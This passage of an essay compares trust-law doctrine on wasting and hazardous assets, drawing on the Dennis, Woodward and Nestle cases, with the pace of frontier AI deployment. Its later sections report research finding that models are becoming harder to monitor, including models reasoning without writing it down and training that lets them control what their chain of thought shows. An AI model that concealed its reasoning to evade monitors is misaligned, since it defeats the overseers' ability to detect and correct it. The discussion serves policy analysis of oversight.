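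The trust in that case owned apartment houses worth about $1.3 million, which brought in about $230,000 a year. McGarey ordered the trustees to depreciate the buildings at 2 per cent a year, the rate used in the dead man's own tax accounts, and so to hold back a little over $20,000 annually. The reserve was to cover only physical wear and obsolescence. The remaindermen would bear the loss if the neighbourhood declined and keep the gain if it improved.

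Other New York judges refused to follow him. Taylor (1935), in *In re the Estate of Edgar*, rejected a reserve but suggested that a trustee who could foresee depreciation, and ought to sell because of it, might have a duty to do so to protect the remainderman.

A reserve at McGarey's rate of 2 per cent a year would have made up most of the Dennis brothers' loss on the Wheaton-Anthony and Alice Buildings. The trust's shares in the two buildings were worth about $290,000 in 1950, and the trust lost about $160,000 on them between then and their sale. Setting aside 2 per cent of the 1950 value each year until each building was sold would have produced about $156,000, even without interest. That figure somewhat overstates what a reserve could have achieved, because part of the value was land, which does not wear out. The reserve would have taken roughly a quarter of the trust's rents in the early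 1950s and left the income beneficiaries with about 6 per cent a year on the value of the property.

Alice Sullivan's will may not have allowed a depreciation reserve, however. It defined net income as what remained after taxes, management, insurance and keeping the buildings fit for tenants, and Boyle acknowledged that this could mean she had not wanted a reserve. The will clearly gave the bank the power to sell, so a sale was the safer basis for calculating what the bank owed.

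Later American statutes let trustees decide whether to set aside reserves for depreciation. A summary of a newer uniform act, published by the Maine Legislature, explains that charging depreciation against income is no longer mandatory. The New York section *Transfers from income to principal for depreciation*, published by the New York State Senate, likewise provides that a trustee "may transfer" a reasonable amount to capital.

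### The notional sale in 1950

Boyle calculated the remaindermen's loss as if the bank had sold both remaining buildings in 1950. He left out the Jones Building, which the bank had already sold at close to its appraised value.

| | Wheaton-Anthony | Alice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the trust's share in 1950 | $68,877.50 | $221,500.00 | $290,377.50 |
| Amount the trust received | $39,712.47 | $90,234.47 | $129,946.94 |
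| Loss | $29,165.03 | $131,265.53 | $160,430.56 |

He then added simple interest at 4 per cent for the 32 years to 1982, which came to $205,351.11. Of the 4 per cent, 3.6 was for inflation and 0.4 was for the growth a prudent investment might have achieved. He did not use an ordinary investment return, because the income beneficiaries would have received most of it. He ordered the bank to pay the total, $365,781.67, into the trust as a surcharge, which is a sum a trustee must pay personally to make good a loss.

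Breyer removed the 0.4 per cent because no evidence showed that the trustee would have done better than inflation, and it was debatable whether any real growth would have belonged to the remaindermen. With interest at 3.6 per cent, the surcharge fell to $345,246.56.

The calculation was rough in ways that mostly helped the bank. With compound interest at 3.6 per cent, the loss of $160,430.56 would have grown to about $497,500. Boyle also subtracted the 1970 and 1979 sale prices from values in 1950 dollars without adjusting for inflation. Breyer noticed this problem but considered only the objections the bank had raised.

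Both judges assumed, to the brothers' benefit, that the proceeds of a sale in 1950 would have kept up with inflation. But the will directed the bank towards mortgages, bonds and savings accounts unless a court approved something else, and Breyer himself observed that long-term bonds had lost value. The proceeds would probably have kept up only if the bank had asked for wider investment powers. It did not ask until 1972, although a statute had allowed such requests since 1896.

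The surcharge was based on a sale in 1950, and a buyer would have taken on every later risk. The bank therefore had to cover the entire fall in price after 1950, including the part due to businesses moving to the suburbs. A reserve on McGarey's terms would have left the remaindermen to bear that part. This seems harsh on a trustee that the court had not found imprudent. The best justification is that a sale was a practical way to protect the remaindermen from both kinds of loss, and the bank never seriously considered one.

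Boyle also removed the bank as trustee, because the lawsuit had made it unlikely that the two sides could work together. He did not ask the income beneficiaries to return anything.

### What the bank should have known

Property values in Providence were unusually high around 1950. Their 1949 level was second only to the peak of 1928 and 1929. The bank argued that this made 1950 an unreasonable date for the imaginary sale. Breyer agreed that it would have been, other things being equal, but Boyle had chosen 1950 because after about that date the bank could no longer claim not to know that its management was unfair.

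By 1950 the bank had run the trust for thirty years, and the buildings were more than half a century old and competing with modern offices. One expert thought the move to the suburbs had begun before 1950 and that its causes, such as rising incomes and more cars, were already visible. Another testified that the bank should have tried to sell sometime between 1947 and 1952, when large investors generally began to diversify. The date was still an approximation, but Breyer had to decide only whether the evidence could support 1950, not whether it was the best choice.

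This reasoning matters to a steward because the duty begins when the trustee ought to know of the harm, so the bank's failure to look did not excuse it. There was almost no record of anyone discussing a sale before 1950, so Boyle concluded that nobody had considered one. The standard was also higher than it would have been for a family friend acting as trustee. According to the FDIC manual, a bank must use the facilities it has or should have, and a court may expect it to investigate more thoroughly than an individual would.

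Court approval did not protect the bank either. In March 1953 it asked a Rhode Island court for permission to buy another thirty-second of the Alice Building for $30,000. The brothers were small children, and a guardian represented them. The court approved the purchase the next day. The bank later argued that this approval also showed that keeping its existing quarter was acceptable. Breyer disagreed because the court had considered only whether buying more was prudent, and nobody had asked it whether keeping the building was fair to the children.

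In 1950 the Alice Building brought its owners $77,500 a year on a value of $886,000, a return of almost 9 per cent. The bank presented its high returns as evidence of good management, but Boyle thought the income beneficiaries must have received more than their fair share, since the bank had spent little or none of the rent on maintaining the buildings' value. If nothing else, he wrote, the high return should have alerted the bank to this.

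The first *Restatement* had also treated a high yield as a problem. Under a section quoted in *Estate of Bothwell*, if a trustee had a duty to sell property and delayed, the proceeds had to be divided fairly between income and capital. The section applied to wasting assets and to property that paid substantially more than other trust investments.

An asset can have a high yield without losing capital, since the owner may have bought it at a bargain price or a tenant may be paying extra for a good location. Boyle's conclusion also depended on the fact that the bank was putting almost nothing back into the buildings. A steward who sees an unusually high return therefore needs to find out where it comes from, and in particular whether it would still be high after the cost of upkeep.

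A trustee who found the problem would not always have to sell. Breyer accepted the hypothetical sale partly because the bank had not shown that selling was impractical or that another step would have worked as well or better. A trustee who could not find a buyer could still have enforced the repairs, modernised the buildings or asked a court for instructions, but this bank had done very little of any of these.

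## Why legislators dropped the duty and what replaced it

The Dennis brothers won without help from the rule in *Howe v Earl of Dartmouth*, and English lawyers routinely drafted wills that excluded it. When the Law Commission proposed abolishing the duty to sell, everyone who responded on that point agreed.

### The case against the old rules

The Law Commission accepted that the rules had a sound principle behind them and objected mainly to the work they caused. A related rule, from *Allhusen v Whittell* (1867), illustrates that work. It made a widow who received the income from her husband's estate contribute to his debts, because she should not keep the income from money that was always going to his creditors. Suppose he owed £1,040, his executors paid the bill a year after he died, and the estate earned 4 per cent in the meantime. The executors would take £1,000 from capital and £40 from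 her income. They had to repeat the calculation for other debts and legacies, using the estate's average return after tax, and an accountant's fee could easily exceed the sums they were moving.

Professional drafters therefore routinely excluded the rules, as the leading textbooks advised. The rules still applied to trusts that arose by implication, whose trustees often had no legal training. The Law Commission thought these trustees were unlikely even to know about the rules.

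Routine exclusion also undermined the legal basis of the duty to sell. Courts had justified the duty by the testator's presumed intention, yet testators who took legal advice regularly signed wills that excluded it. These exclusions are weaker evidence about whether the duty was fair, since the drafters may only have wanted to avoid the arithmetic.

The rules also treated government stock as safe, which assumed low inflation. A bond repays a fixed number of pounds. If prices rise by 4 per cent a year, £100,000 repaid after twenty years will buy only what about £45,600 buys today. Share prices and dividends tend to grow with the economy, so investors came to see shares as better long-term protection against inflation and accepted lower dividends to hold them.

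This reversed the effect of the second branch of the rule. If the trust's shares pay 2 per cent and grow, limiting the widow to 4 per cent protects nobody, and the trust owes her another 2 per cent a year, which she may not receive until the trustee sells.

In 1984 Ralph Scane, a Toronto law professor, described the trustee's position in *Policing Investment Decisions of Trustees in Trusts for Successive Beneficiaries*. Lenders faced a certain loss of purchasing power, he wrote, while buyers of shares had a chance of avoiding that loss but might lose money outright. He quoted *Harvard College v Amory*: "Do what you will, the capital is at hazard".

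### How the Trustee Act 2000 emptied the rule

Parliament had made the duty to sell nearly irrelevant before abolishing it. The Trustee Act 2000 replaced a restrictive statute of 1961 and let trustees make almost any investment an outright owner could. Authorised investments were already exempt from the duty, however wasting or hazardous they were, so the Act left little that trustees had to sell.

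The shipping shares yield 12 per cent and have a one in twenty risk of collapse each year. Before the Act, a trustee who received them under a will might well have had to sell them. Afterwards they were authorised unless the will provided otherwise, although their risk of collapse had not changed. The official notes to the *Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013* give ethical restrictions in a trust's terms as an example of what could still make an investment unauthorised.

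One respondent to the Law Commission, W. A. Lee, said that the duty to sell belonged to an "investment-by-investment, list bound approach". The list determined both what a trustee had to sell and what the trustee could buy with the proceeds, so the duty no longer worked without it.

The Trustee Act gave trustees other duties in exchange for their freedom. They must take reasonable care, and under section 4 they must review the investments from time to time and consider whether to change them. The review must cover whether each investment suits the trust and whether the trust needs to spread its money over different investments. The Law Commission thought this review served a similar purpose to the duty to sell.

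Section 4 is only partly comparable to the old duty. It covers far more trusts, and trustees must keep reconsidering whether to sell. But it requires them only to consider a sale, and a trustee who decides against one has complied if the decision was careful and fair.

### What section 1 of the 2013 Act changed

Section 1 of the *Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013* disapplies five things for new trusts:

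- The first branch of *Howe v Earl of Dartmouth*, the duty to sell.
- The second branch, which limits the life tenant's income until the sale.
- The rule in *Re Earl of Chesterfield's Trusts*, which gives the life tenant a share of a delayed payment.
- The rule in *Allhusen v Whittell* about debts and legacies.
- Section 2 of the Apportionment Act 1870, which treats income as building up from day to day. Under that section, if a life tenant died halfway through the period that a dividend covered, half the dividend went to the life tenant's estate. Under a new trust, whoever is entitled to income when the dividend arrives takes all of it.

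A new trust is one that arises on or after 1 October 2013, when section 1 came into force, even if it arises under an older power. The old rules still apply to earlier trusts unless the terms of the trust exclude them. The Act extends only to England and Wales.

Trustees of new trusts still have the power to sell anything they would once have had a duty to sell. Anyone making a trust can restore the old rules by showing that intention in the trust's terms, or can order the trustees to sell. The Law Commission also wanted to abolish two rules on sharing the loss when a borrower defaults, but section 1 does not list them.

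The official notes confirm that section 1 does not change the general duty of impartiality. Parliament removed only the fixed rules that judges had derived from that duty for particular situations.

The Law Commission had originally planned to fill the gap left by the repeal with a power of allocation, which would let trustees invest for the best overall return and then divide it fairly, whether it arrived as dividends or as growth. The tax authority replied that it would treat a trust with this power as one whose trustees choose who receives the income. Such a trust would pay income tax at 40 per cent instead of 20 on most income other than dividends. It could also face a 20 per cent inheritance tax charge at the start and further charges of up to 6 per cent every ten years. Few families would have used the power on those terms, and the Law Commission dropped it.

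Edward Nugee, a barrister, had warned about this problem and wanted the power of allocation to replace the *Chesterfield* rule when trustees sensibly wait for a large future payment. The Law Commission conceded that abolishing fair rules without a replacement could produce unfair results, but answered that trustees should balance their investments when they buy them. That does little for a widow whose husband has already left the trust an asset of this kind, unless the trustees can sell it at a decent price or have some other power to help her.

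Section 4 of the Act gives charities more freedom. A charity can choose to invest its permanent endowment without having to balance capital and income returns, though regulations may require it to maintain the fund's long-term value as far as practicable.

### The American rules

American law dropped the labels more openly. The investment part of the American Law Institute's third *Restatement of Trusts*, published in 1992, focuses on the portfolio, meaning everything a trust holds. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act followed in 1994 as a model for state legislatures, and nearly all of them have enacted some version of it. *Section 3* of the Massachusetts Legislature's version requires a trustee's decision about a single asset to be considered in the context of the whole portfolio and the strategy behind it, and requires the trustee to take account of inflation.

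The model act lets a trustee hold any type of property if the portfolio as a whole suits the trust. It also requires the trustee to invest impartially and, generally, to diversify.

The shipping shares show why no type of asset is forbidden. Suppose the trustee puts £1,000 into each of a hundred such ventures instead of £100,000 into one, and that the ventures fail independently. In an average year five collapse and the other ninety-five pay £11,400. The trustee can spend £5,000 on replacing the failures and still pay the widow £6,400, compared with £4,000 from a bond. Ten or more ventures will fail in roughly one year out of thirty-five, and ten failures would leave her only £800. But there is now almost no chance of losing everything, so a trustee can reasonably hold the portfolio even though each venture is as hazardous as before.

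American trustees can also move money between income and principal, the American word for capital, as the Law Commission wanted English trustees to be able to do. The Uniform Fiduciary Income and Principal Act (2018), another model statute, lets them do so if it will help them to be impartial. A 1997 model act had introduced a narrower version of the power.

Suppose a portfolio of shares worth £100,000 pays dividends of 2 per cent and grows by 5 per cent in a typical year. Without the power, the widow gets £2,000 and the children get all the growth, so a trustee who wants to be fair may have to buy bonds that return less overall. With the power, the trustee can keep the shares, pay her the £2,000 of dividends and add £2,000 from capital. She receives as much as a 4 per cent bond would pay, and the fund still grows by £3,000.

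American legislators still distinguished wasting assets from others. The trustee no longer had to sell an asset merely because it was wasting, but under the 1997 act only a tenth of the receipts from a liquidating asset counted as income. The widow would have received £1,500 a year from the ten-year lease that brings in £15,000, unless the trustee used the power to adjust.

### Fairness after the labels

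A trustee can breach the general duty by keeping an asset that the old rule does not cover. In *Re Smith*, the Ontario case about the Imperial Oil shares, the trustee was wrong to keep the shares when they paid the mother so little, even though the first branch of *Howe v Earl of Dartmouth* could not apply to them. Repealing the rule would not have changed that result.

Scane suggested that courts in such cases might treat an investment as authorised only if it is also prudent, and that prudence requires some balance between successive beneficiaries. A trustee could therefore hold only respectable assets and still have an unauthorised mix. The trustee's duty would be to convert the whole portfolio into a balanced one, rather than to sell a single asset.

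Scane's main example was *Re Lauer and Stekl*, which reached the Supreme Court of Canada in 1975. Mr Stekl had left his estate on trust for his daughter for life and then for her children. Much of it was land that earned nothing, and the trust also held shares and an unsecured loan that paid nothing. The will gave the trustees a very wide power of investment, but the courts decided that the daughter should be credited with a notional income on all these assets. Scane inferred that the problem was the mix of assets, since most of them would have been acceptable individually. His reading is reasonable, although the judges did not give that explanation.

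He found further support in *Lottman v Stanford*. The Ontario Court of Appeal set the life tenant's notional income at 7 per cent in that case, though the Supreme Court of Canada later reversed its decision about land. Over the relevant years, five-year mortgages paid between 9.25 and 12.25 per cent, and shares paid roughly 2.7 to 5.3 per cent. The 7 per cent figure makes sense only if the Court of Appeal expected a fair-minded trustee to hold many shares, giving up some current income to protect the value of the capital.

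English judges were more reluctant to require a particular result. The claimant in *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* was a remainderman whose grandfather had died in 1922, leaving a trust fund of about £50,000. When her father, the last life tenant, died in 1986, the fund was worth £269,203. She calculated that it would have needed to be worth about £1 million to keep up with retail prices. The part in ordinary shares alone would have been worth more than £1.8 million if it had followed the share index.

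Hoffmann J rejected her claim in 1988. He said that trustees must "act fairly", and he thought they could give some weight to the life tenant's need for income, or to the fact that the testator had known the life tenant and might never have met the remainderman. He thought any trustee could preserve a fund's value in pounds by buying government stock, but could only hope to preserve its purchasing power. He also accepted that courts should judge modern trustees by the risk of the whole portfolio.

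The bank won again in the Court of Appeal of England and Wales in *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992), though the judges criticised it for misunderstanding its investment powers and failing to review the fund regularly. The claimant lost because she could not prove that a competent trustee would have left her better off. On her own figures, the fund had kept only about 27 per cent of its purchasing power. A duty that courts apply by judgement rather than formula can therefore leave a remainderman with a large loss and no remedy.

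### Woodward School and the danger of caution

A Massachusetts trustee lost a case over the same kind of damage. In 1822 former president John Adams gave land to the town of Quincy to pay for a church and then a school. His first deed directed the town to put the profits into "some solid public fund" of Massachusetts or the United States. His idea of a safe investment was evidently the same as Lord Eldon's twenty years earlier.

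The school closed in 1907. In 1953 a court made the Woodward School for Girls the sole income beneficiary of this fund and a smaller one left by Adams's grandson. Quincy, by then a city, remained the trustee. The two funds held about $282,000 in cash and investments at the end of 1952, along with land assessed at $102,325, according to the trial judge's findings, which appear in the Massachusetts Division of Local Services' *Current Developments in Municipal Law* (2011).

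In 1973 a bank suggested that Quincy put 60 per cent of the money into shares, 35 per cent into bonds and 5 per cent into cash. The city, which then had about 90 per cent in bonds, did not adopt the plan, and by 1990 it held almost nothing but fixed-income investments. Nonprofit Issues' *Trustee for Charity Must Invest Income-Only Fund for Growth* reports that the fund was worth about $345,000 in 2005 and had produced more than $700,000 of income.

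That figure included money from land sold since 1953, but it must have left out the old school building, which Quincy still held and which the judge called the fund's most valuable asset. American consumer prices had risen about sevenfold in the meantime, so the cash and investments had kept about a sixth of their purchasing power, even counting the land sales.

The trial judge removed Quincy as trustee and awarded the school about $2.99 million. According to the legal research service Midpage's summary of *The Woodward School for Girls, Inc. v. City of Quincy*, this included about $1.14 million for growth the fund had missed and $1.61 million in interest. That leaves roughly $240,000 for everything else, including the city's sales of land for less than it was worth.

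Quincy appealed to the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, which had decided *Kinmonth v Brigham* in 1862. The city argued that because the school was entitled only to income, a trustee should produce as much of it as possible. It cited earlier cases in which courts had let trustees of family trusts favour a life tenant's income. In 2014 the court distinguished those cases because the school might need income forever. A trustee who spends the real value of such a fund harms the same beneficiary later. The court held that Quincy should at least have considered how to protect the principal from inflation, and that a prudent investor would have noticed the problem long before 2008.

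The court rejected the trial judge's calculation of the missed growth. The judge had asked what the fund would have been worth if Quincy had followed the bank's suggestion in 1973, but trustees have to make their own decisions and need not follow an adviser. The lower court therefore had to work out the least a prudent investor would have done, given what was known at the time. The Massachusetts Appeals Court later recounted in *Thomas P. Jalkut, trustee vs. City of Quincy & others* (2024) that the award was modified and nobody appealed again.

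The outcome differed from *Nestle* partly because the beneficiary was a school. A widow may reasonably want more income at her grandchildren's expense, but a school that expects to last for centuries has less reason to put current income ahead of its future. A Massachusetts statute also required trustees to consider inflation. Goodwin's *The Woodward Case*, a law firm's guide to the decision, reads it as imposing a duty to invest with inflation in mind unless there are special circumstances.

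Quincy had also lost the school income by leasing out the old school building. In 1972 it leased the property to the local historical society for fifty years at $100 a month. The trial judge put the return at about 0.00064 per cent, but he probably meant 0.064 per cent, since the first figure implies a property worth almost $190 million and the second about $1.9 million. He held that the lease was a breach of duty. The Supreme Judicial Court let the lease stand in 2016 because one of its own justices had approved it in advance, in a case brought to protect the trustee from this complaint. A similar defence had failed in the Dennis case, where the earlier approval covered a different question.

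### Can a steward still call an asset hazardous?

This is a serious problem for the comparison with AI, because calling fast deployment a hazardous asset borrows a category that trust lawyers have largely abandoned. They did so with good reason, since the labels misled people. The Manitoba Law Reform Commission noted that the list of supposedly safe investments hardly changed over forty years that included two world wars, a great depression and unprecedented inflation. Trustees who kept to safe assets could be steadily using up the capital, and in the Woodward case the wasting asset turned out to be the bonds.

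A critic could say the same about slow deployment of AI. It may deprive people of benefits they never learn they could have had, yet it looks safe because nothing dramatic happens. On this view, a steward who treats speed as hazardous and delay as safe repeats Quincy's mistake.

The objection defeats any attempt to settle the matter by classification, but it does not show that a steward may ignore who gains and who loses. The duty of impartiality survived in both countries, and neither *Re Smith* nor the Dennis case depended on an asset being wasting or hazardous in the old sense. As recently as 2026, in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *In the Matter of the Estate of Elizabeth Joan Karrow, Deceased*, a beneficiary argued that trustees had failed to keep an even hand and had used up the capital. The Woodward decision depended on how the bonds were affecting the fund's later income.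 The same test applies to both fast and slow deployment, and it requires evidence about the effects of each.

A looser duty of impartiality survived, however. *Nestle* suggests that a steward who honestly weighed the interests of later people could favour present people considerably without acting unfairly. Impartiality alone would not establish that a steward must slow deployment.

The law became relaxed about hazardous assets, such as the shipping shares, because the rest of a trustee's portfolio will survive if one venture fails. But suppose that all hundred ventures send their ships in a single convoy, and that each year there is a one in twenty chance that a storm sinks it. The average dividends and losses are the same as before, but the chance of losing everything within ten years is back to about 40 per cent, and dividing the money among a hundred companies does not reduce it.

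Portfolio theory also covers risks that do not average out. A stock market crash hurts nearly all shares at once, but trustees may still accept that risk because investors usually earn more for bearing it. Trustees can also limit the risk by keeping some of the fund in other assets, and after most crashes part of the fund is left and can recover. None of this helps if the loss would destroy the whole fund. The trustee in the convoy example could save £5,000 a year in a bank to cover storm losses, but that reserve would be lost too if the same storm destroyed the bank. Whether a failure of frontier AI could cause a loss on that scale is a question of fact. If it could, the modern tolerance of hazardous assets gives a steward no reason to accept the risk.

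## Fast frontier AI deployment tested against the definitions

Wasting and hazardous assets both pay good income at the expense of capital, so comparing them with AI requires distinguishing income from capital. Income here means the benefits people now get from frontier AI, such as a maths lesson, finished software or a company's profit. Capital means what future people will need: survival, human control over AI, secure infrastructure, working institutions and human skill.

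Some of these kinds of capital recover better than others. A hospital can restore its computers within a few weeks of an attack, and a country can rebuild a neglected school system in a generation. But nobody can bring back a population that has died out, and people who lost control of AI systems more capable than themselves might never regain it. A steward should therefore worry more about a small risk to survival or control than about an equally small risk to infrastructure.

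Some benefits are both income and capital. A child who learns fractions from an AI tutor enjoys the lesson now and keeps the skill for decades. Trustees have a similar problem with a company that reinvests its profits instead of paying dividends.

### Weak points in the match

Judges justified the duty to sell by presuming that a testator wanted each beneficiary to benefit, but AI deployment has no testator. The best reply is that the presumption applied when a will didn't address the question. A trustee who wanted to favour the widow needed permission in the will, and a steward who wants to favour present people has no such permission. But this reply works only if the steward owes later people something. The courts could take that for granted because the will had named the remaindermen. Whether people now owe anything to people in the next century is a moral question outside trust law.

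There is also no agreed fund. Hoar could value Kinmonth's partnership in dollars as of Kinmonth's death, but nobody can do that for human control over AI. A trustee can offset a loss on one holding with a gain on another because both are sums of money, but a steward has no common unit for comparing safer software with weaker oversight. Still, a trustee who overplants a farm can tell that the soil is getting worse without valuing it. A steward could likewise track each kind of capital separately and notice when one declines, even without knowing whether a gain elsewhere makes up for it.

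The lack of a court is more serious, because a court can make a trustee produce accounts. The nearest thing to an auditor of a frontier laboratory is an outside evaluator such as METR, which assesses the safety of AI companies' systems. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did such an assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from a risk report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had written about itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

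For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators much more access but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, since helping rivals speed up might add to the risk, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the conclusions.

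One can answer that a trustee owes duties whether or not anyone sues. The Providence bank gave its beneficiaries no account for 55 years and treated the remaindermen unfairly for much of that time. The standard stays the same when there is no court to enforce it, but stewards then judge their own conduct, so their assurances deserve less weight than audited accounts would.

Most living people belong to both classes. A woman of forty wants good medical advice this year and a working bank in 2056. Trust law can handle this overlap because it classifies interests, not people. The Woodward School was the only income beneficiary of its fund, and the court still protected its future income from being sacrificed for present income. The overlap is a bigger problem when deciding who would bear a loss.

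### The present yield

A trustee compares an asset's yield with what a safe investment would pay. The yield of fast deployment is therefore the benefit it adds over slower deployment. Suppose an AI tutor would reach a country's schools in 2026 under one policy and in 2028 under another. The faster policy's yield is the two years of tutoring that pupils would otherwise have missed. Tutoring from 2028 onwards doesn't count, because pupils would have had it under either policy.

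If the tutor taught well, pupils who would otherwise miss out could gain a lot. Children go through school once, so later lessons would not fully make up for the ones they missed.

Much of the yield is still a forecast, however. The AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that recent progress "promises a wide range of benefits". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, pointed to the company's deals for $500 billion of computing capacity. Spending on that scale is evidence of what a company expects to earn, but it is a cost until the earnings arrive.

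A high yield can also be a sign of neglected upkeep. Boyle thought the Alice Building paid so well partly because the bank was spending almost nothing on maintaining it. The upkeep of frontier AI includes testing, monitoring and safeguards, and some insiders think companies skimp on it. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much.

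Companies also fail to carry out upkeep they have already decided on. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin with a list of safety measures that had lost the company a lot of business, including strict biological safeguards and a delay to its Mythos model. Amodei and Benton could both be right, since a company can spend heavily on upkeep and still spend less than the asset requires. The present yield may well be high for some uses, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much would remain after paying for proper upkeep.

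### Does deployment waste anything?

Frontier models and the chips that run them are wasting assets for their owners. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, while its August report focused on Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor. A company that spends $1 billion on chips that will be worthless in five years has to earn $200 million a year, on top of its running costs, to get its money back. If it earns less than that, its shareholders and lenders lose money.

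That loss has little to do with later generations. The children in a family trust lose when a lease runs out because they were due to inherit it, but people in 2060 are not due to inherit chips from 2026 and would not want them.

The more important claim is that deployment uses up a shared resource: the time people have to learn to oversee AI before they depend on it. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says oversight includes auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. These all depend on monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell, from a system's actions and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

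AI models are becoming harder to monitor. In May 2026 the institute warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. In its December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested new models and found that many properties relevant to monitoring were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Monitoring is still useful, but the institute saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself, as the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

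This also threatens working institutions. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argued that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. A court or regulator that cannot find out what a system did will struggle to decide who should be held responsible for it.

But the evidence does not show that deployment causes the decline. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) looked for causes in how developers build models. They studied the written reasoning, or "chain of thought", that many models produce before they answer and that monitors can read. Models with better initial training or certain designs could do more reasoning without writing it down. Later training, by trial and reward or on text written by other models, could make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. The researchers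 called these imperfect measures of monitorability, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent.

If they are right, a powerful model would be hard to monitor even if the laboratory that trained it never released it. Another company could sell millions of copies of an older, easily monitored model without making oversight any harder. Deployment makes oversight harder indirectly, by funding the next round of training and by making people depend on systems before they can oversee them well. So the shared asset wastes mainly because of the pace of development.

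Suppose researchers need four years to find a reliable way to oversee a certain kind of model. If developers build such models in three years, people will spend a year using them without reliable oversight. If developers take six, researchers will have two years to spare. A trustee can't change when a ten-year lease runs out, but the steward in this case partly decides how much time researchers have.

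Slower development would help only if someone used the extra time for research. Deployment can also shorten the four years, because real use exposes failures that researchers had not thought to test for. Better models may also make better monitors. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier AI agent to check another as typical practice. Whether fast development uses up the time for oversight depends on whether models are improving faster than the means of monitoring them. The institute's tests suggest that models are ahead for now.

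### What deployment adds to the capital

A farmer can also make a farm more valuable while working it, by draining the fields and improving the soil. Some uses of frontier AI resemble this, most clearly in software security.

Ordinary testing runs a program on some inputs and checks whether it fails. A formal proof covers every input within stated limits, and a simple program can check each step.

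If an AI system proves today that a widely used piece of software is free of a certain kind of fault, people who use that software in ten years can still benefit with almost no further effort or expense. Each proof covers only what it states, though, and someone who changes the software may have to write a new one.

AI is already helping with ordinary repairs, the sort of work that the Providence bank kept putting off. Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that AI was letting people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports his examples: large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than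 a thousand in a month.

Mathematics is perhaps the purest case of added capital, because a theorem never wears out and any number of people can use it. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 problem about points in a plane, as The Decoder reported in May 2026 in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*.

The date of a theorem may matter little to later people, though. Someone born in 2050 inherits the same result whether a machine proved it in 2026 or 2036, and the earlier date helps them only if others used the extra ten years to build on it. Security repairs are different, because attackers cannot exploit a bug in 2027 if it was fixed in 2026. So evidence that AI adds to capital is not always evidence that deploying it fast adds more.

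People's skills may grow or shrink depending on how they use AI tools. A pupil may learn more than from class alone by working through mistakes with an AI tutor, or less by copying its answers. A teacher who leads the lessons is more likely to notice which is happening.

### How serious is the hazard?

The gravest risk that companies assess is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be "very low" in February 2026 and raised its estimate to "low" in August.

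Jurkovic and colleagues thought "low" was probably right for the models of July 2026, but mainly because those models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They also doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The reason for the low risk rating matters more than the rating itself, because the rating depends on limits to capability that developers are working to remove. A trustee who hears that a shipping venture is safe because its ships are still in port will want to know what happens when they sail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

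A low risk this year does not settle the question, as some invented figures show. If the chance of a catastrophe were one in a thousand every year, the total chance over ten years would be about 1 per cent. If it started at one in a thousand but doubled every year, the total would be about 3 per cent after five years and 72 per cent after ten. A steward therefore needs to know whether safeguards are improving as fast as capabilities, and METR's review offers little reassurance that they are.

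There is already evidence of smaller harms. In September 2026 software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Attackers were combining software built for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). One such tool was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October.

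The same NCSC warning contains good reasons not to exaggerate the threat. Attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. AI tools made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but gave attackers no new kind of ability. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might change.

Organisations that neglected their systems are partly to blame. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed. An old weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now cause trouble within minutes, so these organisations have less time to fix it. The Providence buildings lost value through a similar mixture of neglect and a changing neighbourhood. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders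 for now, because automated defences were not yet reliable.

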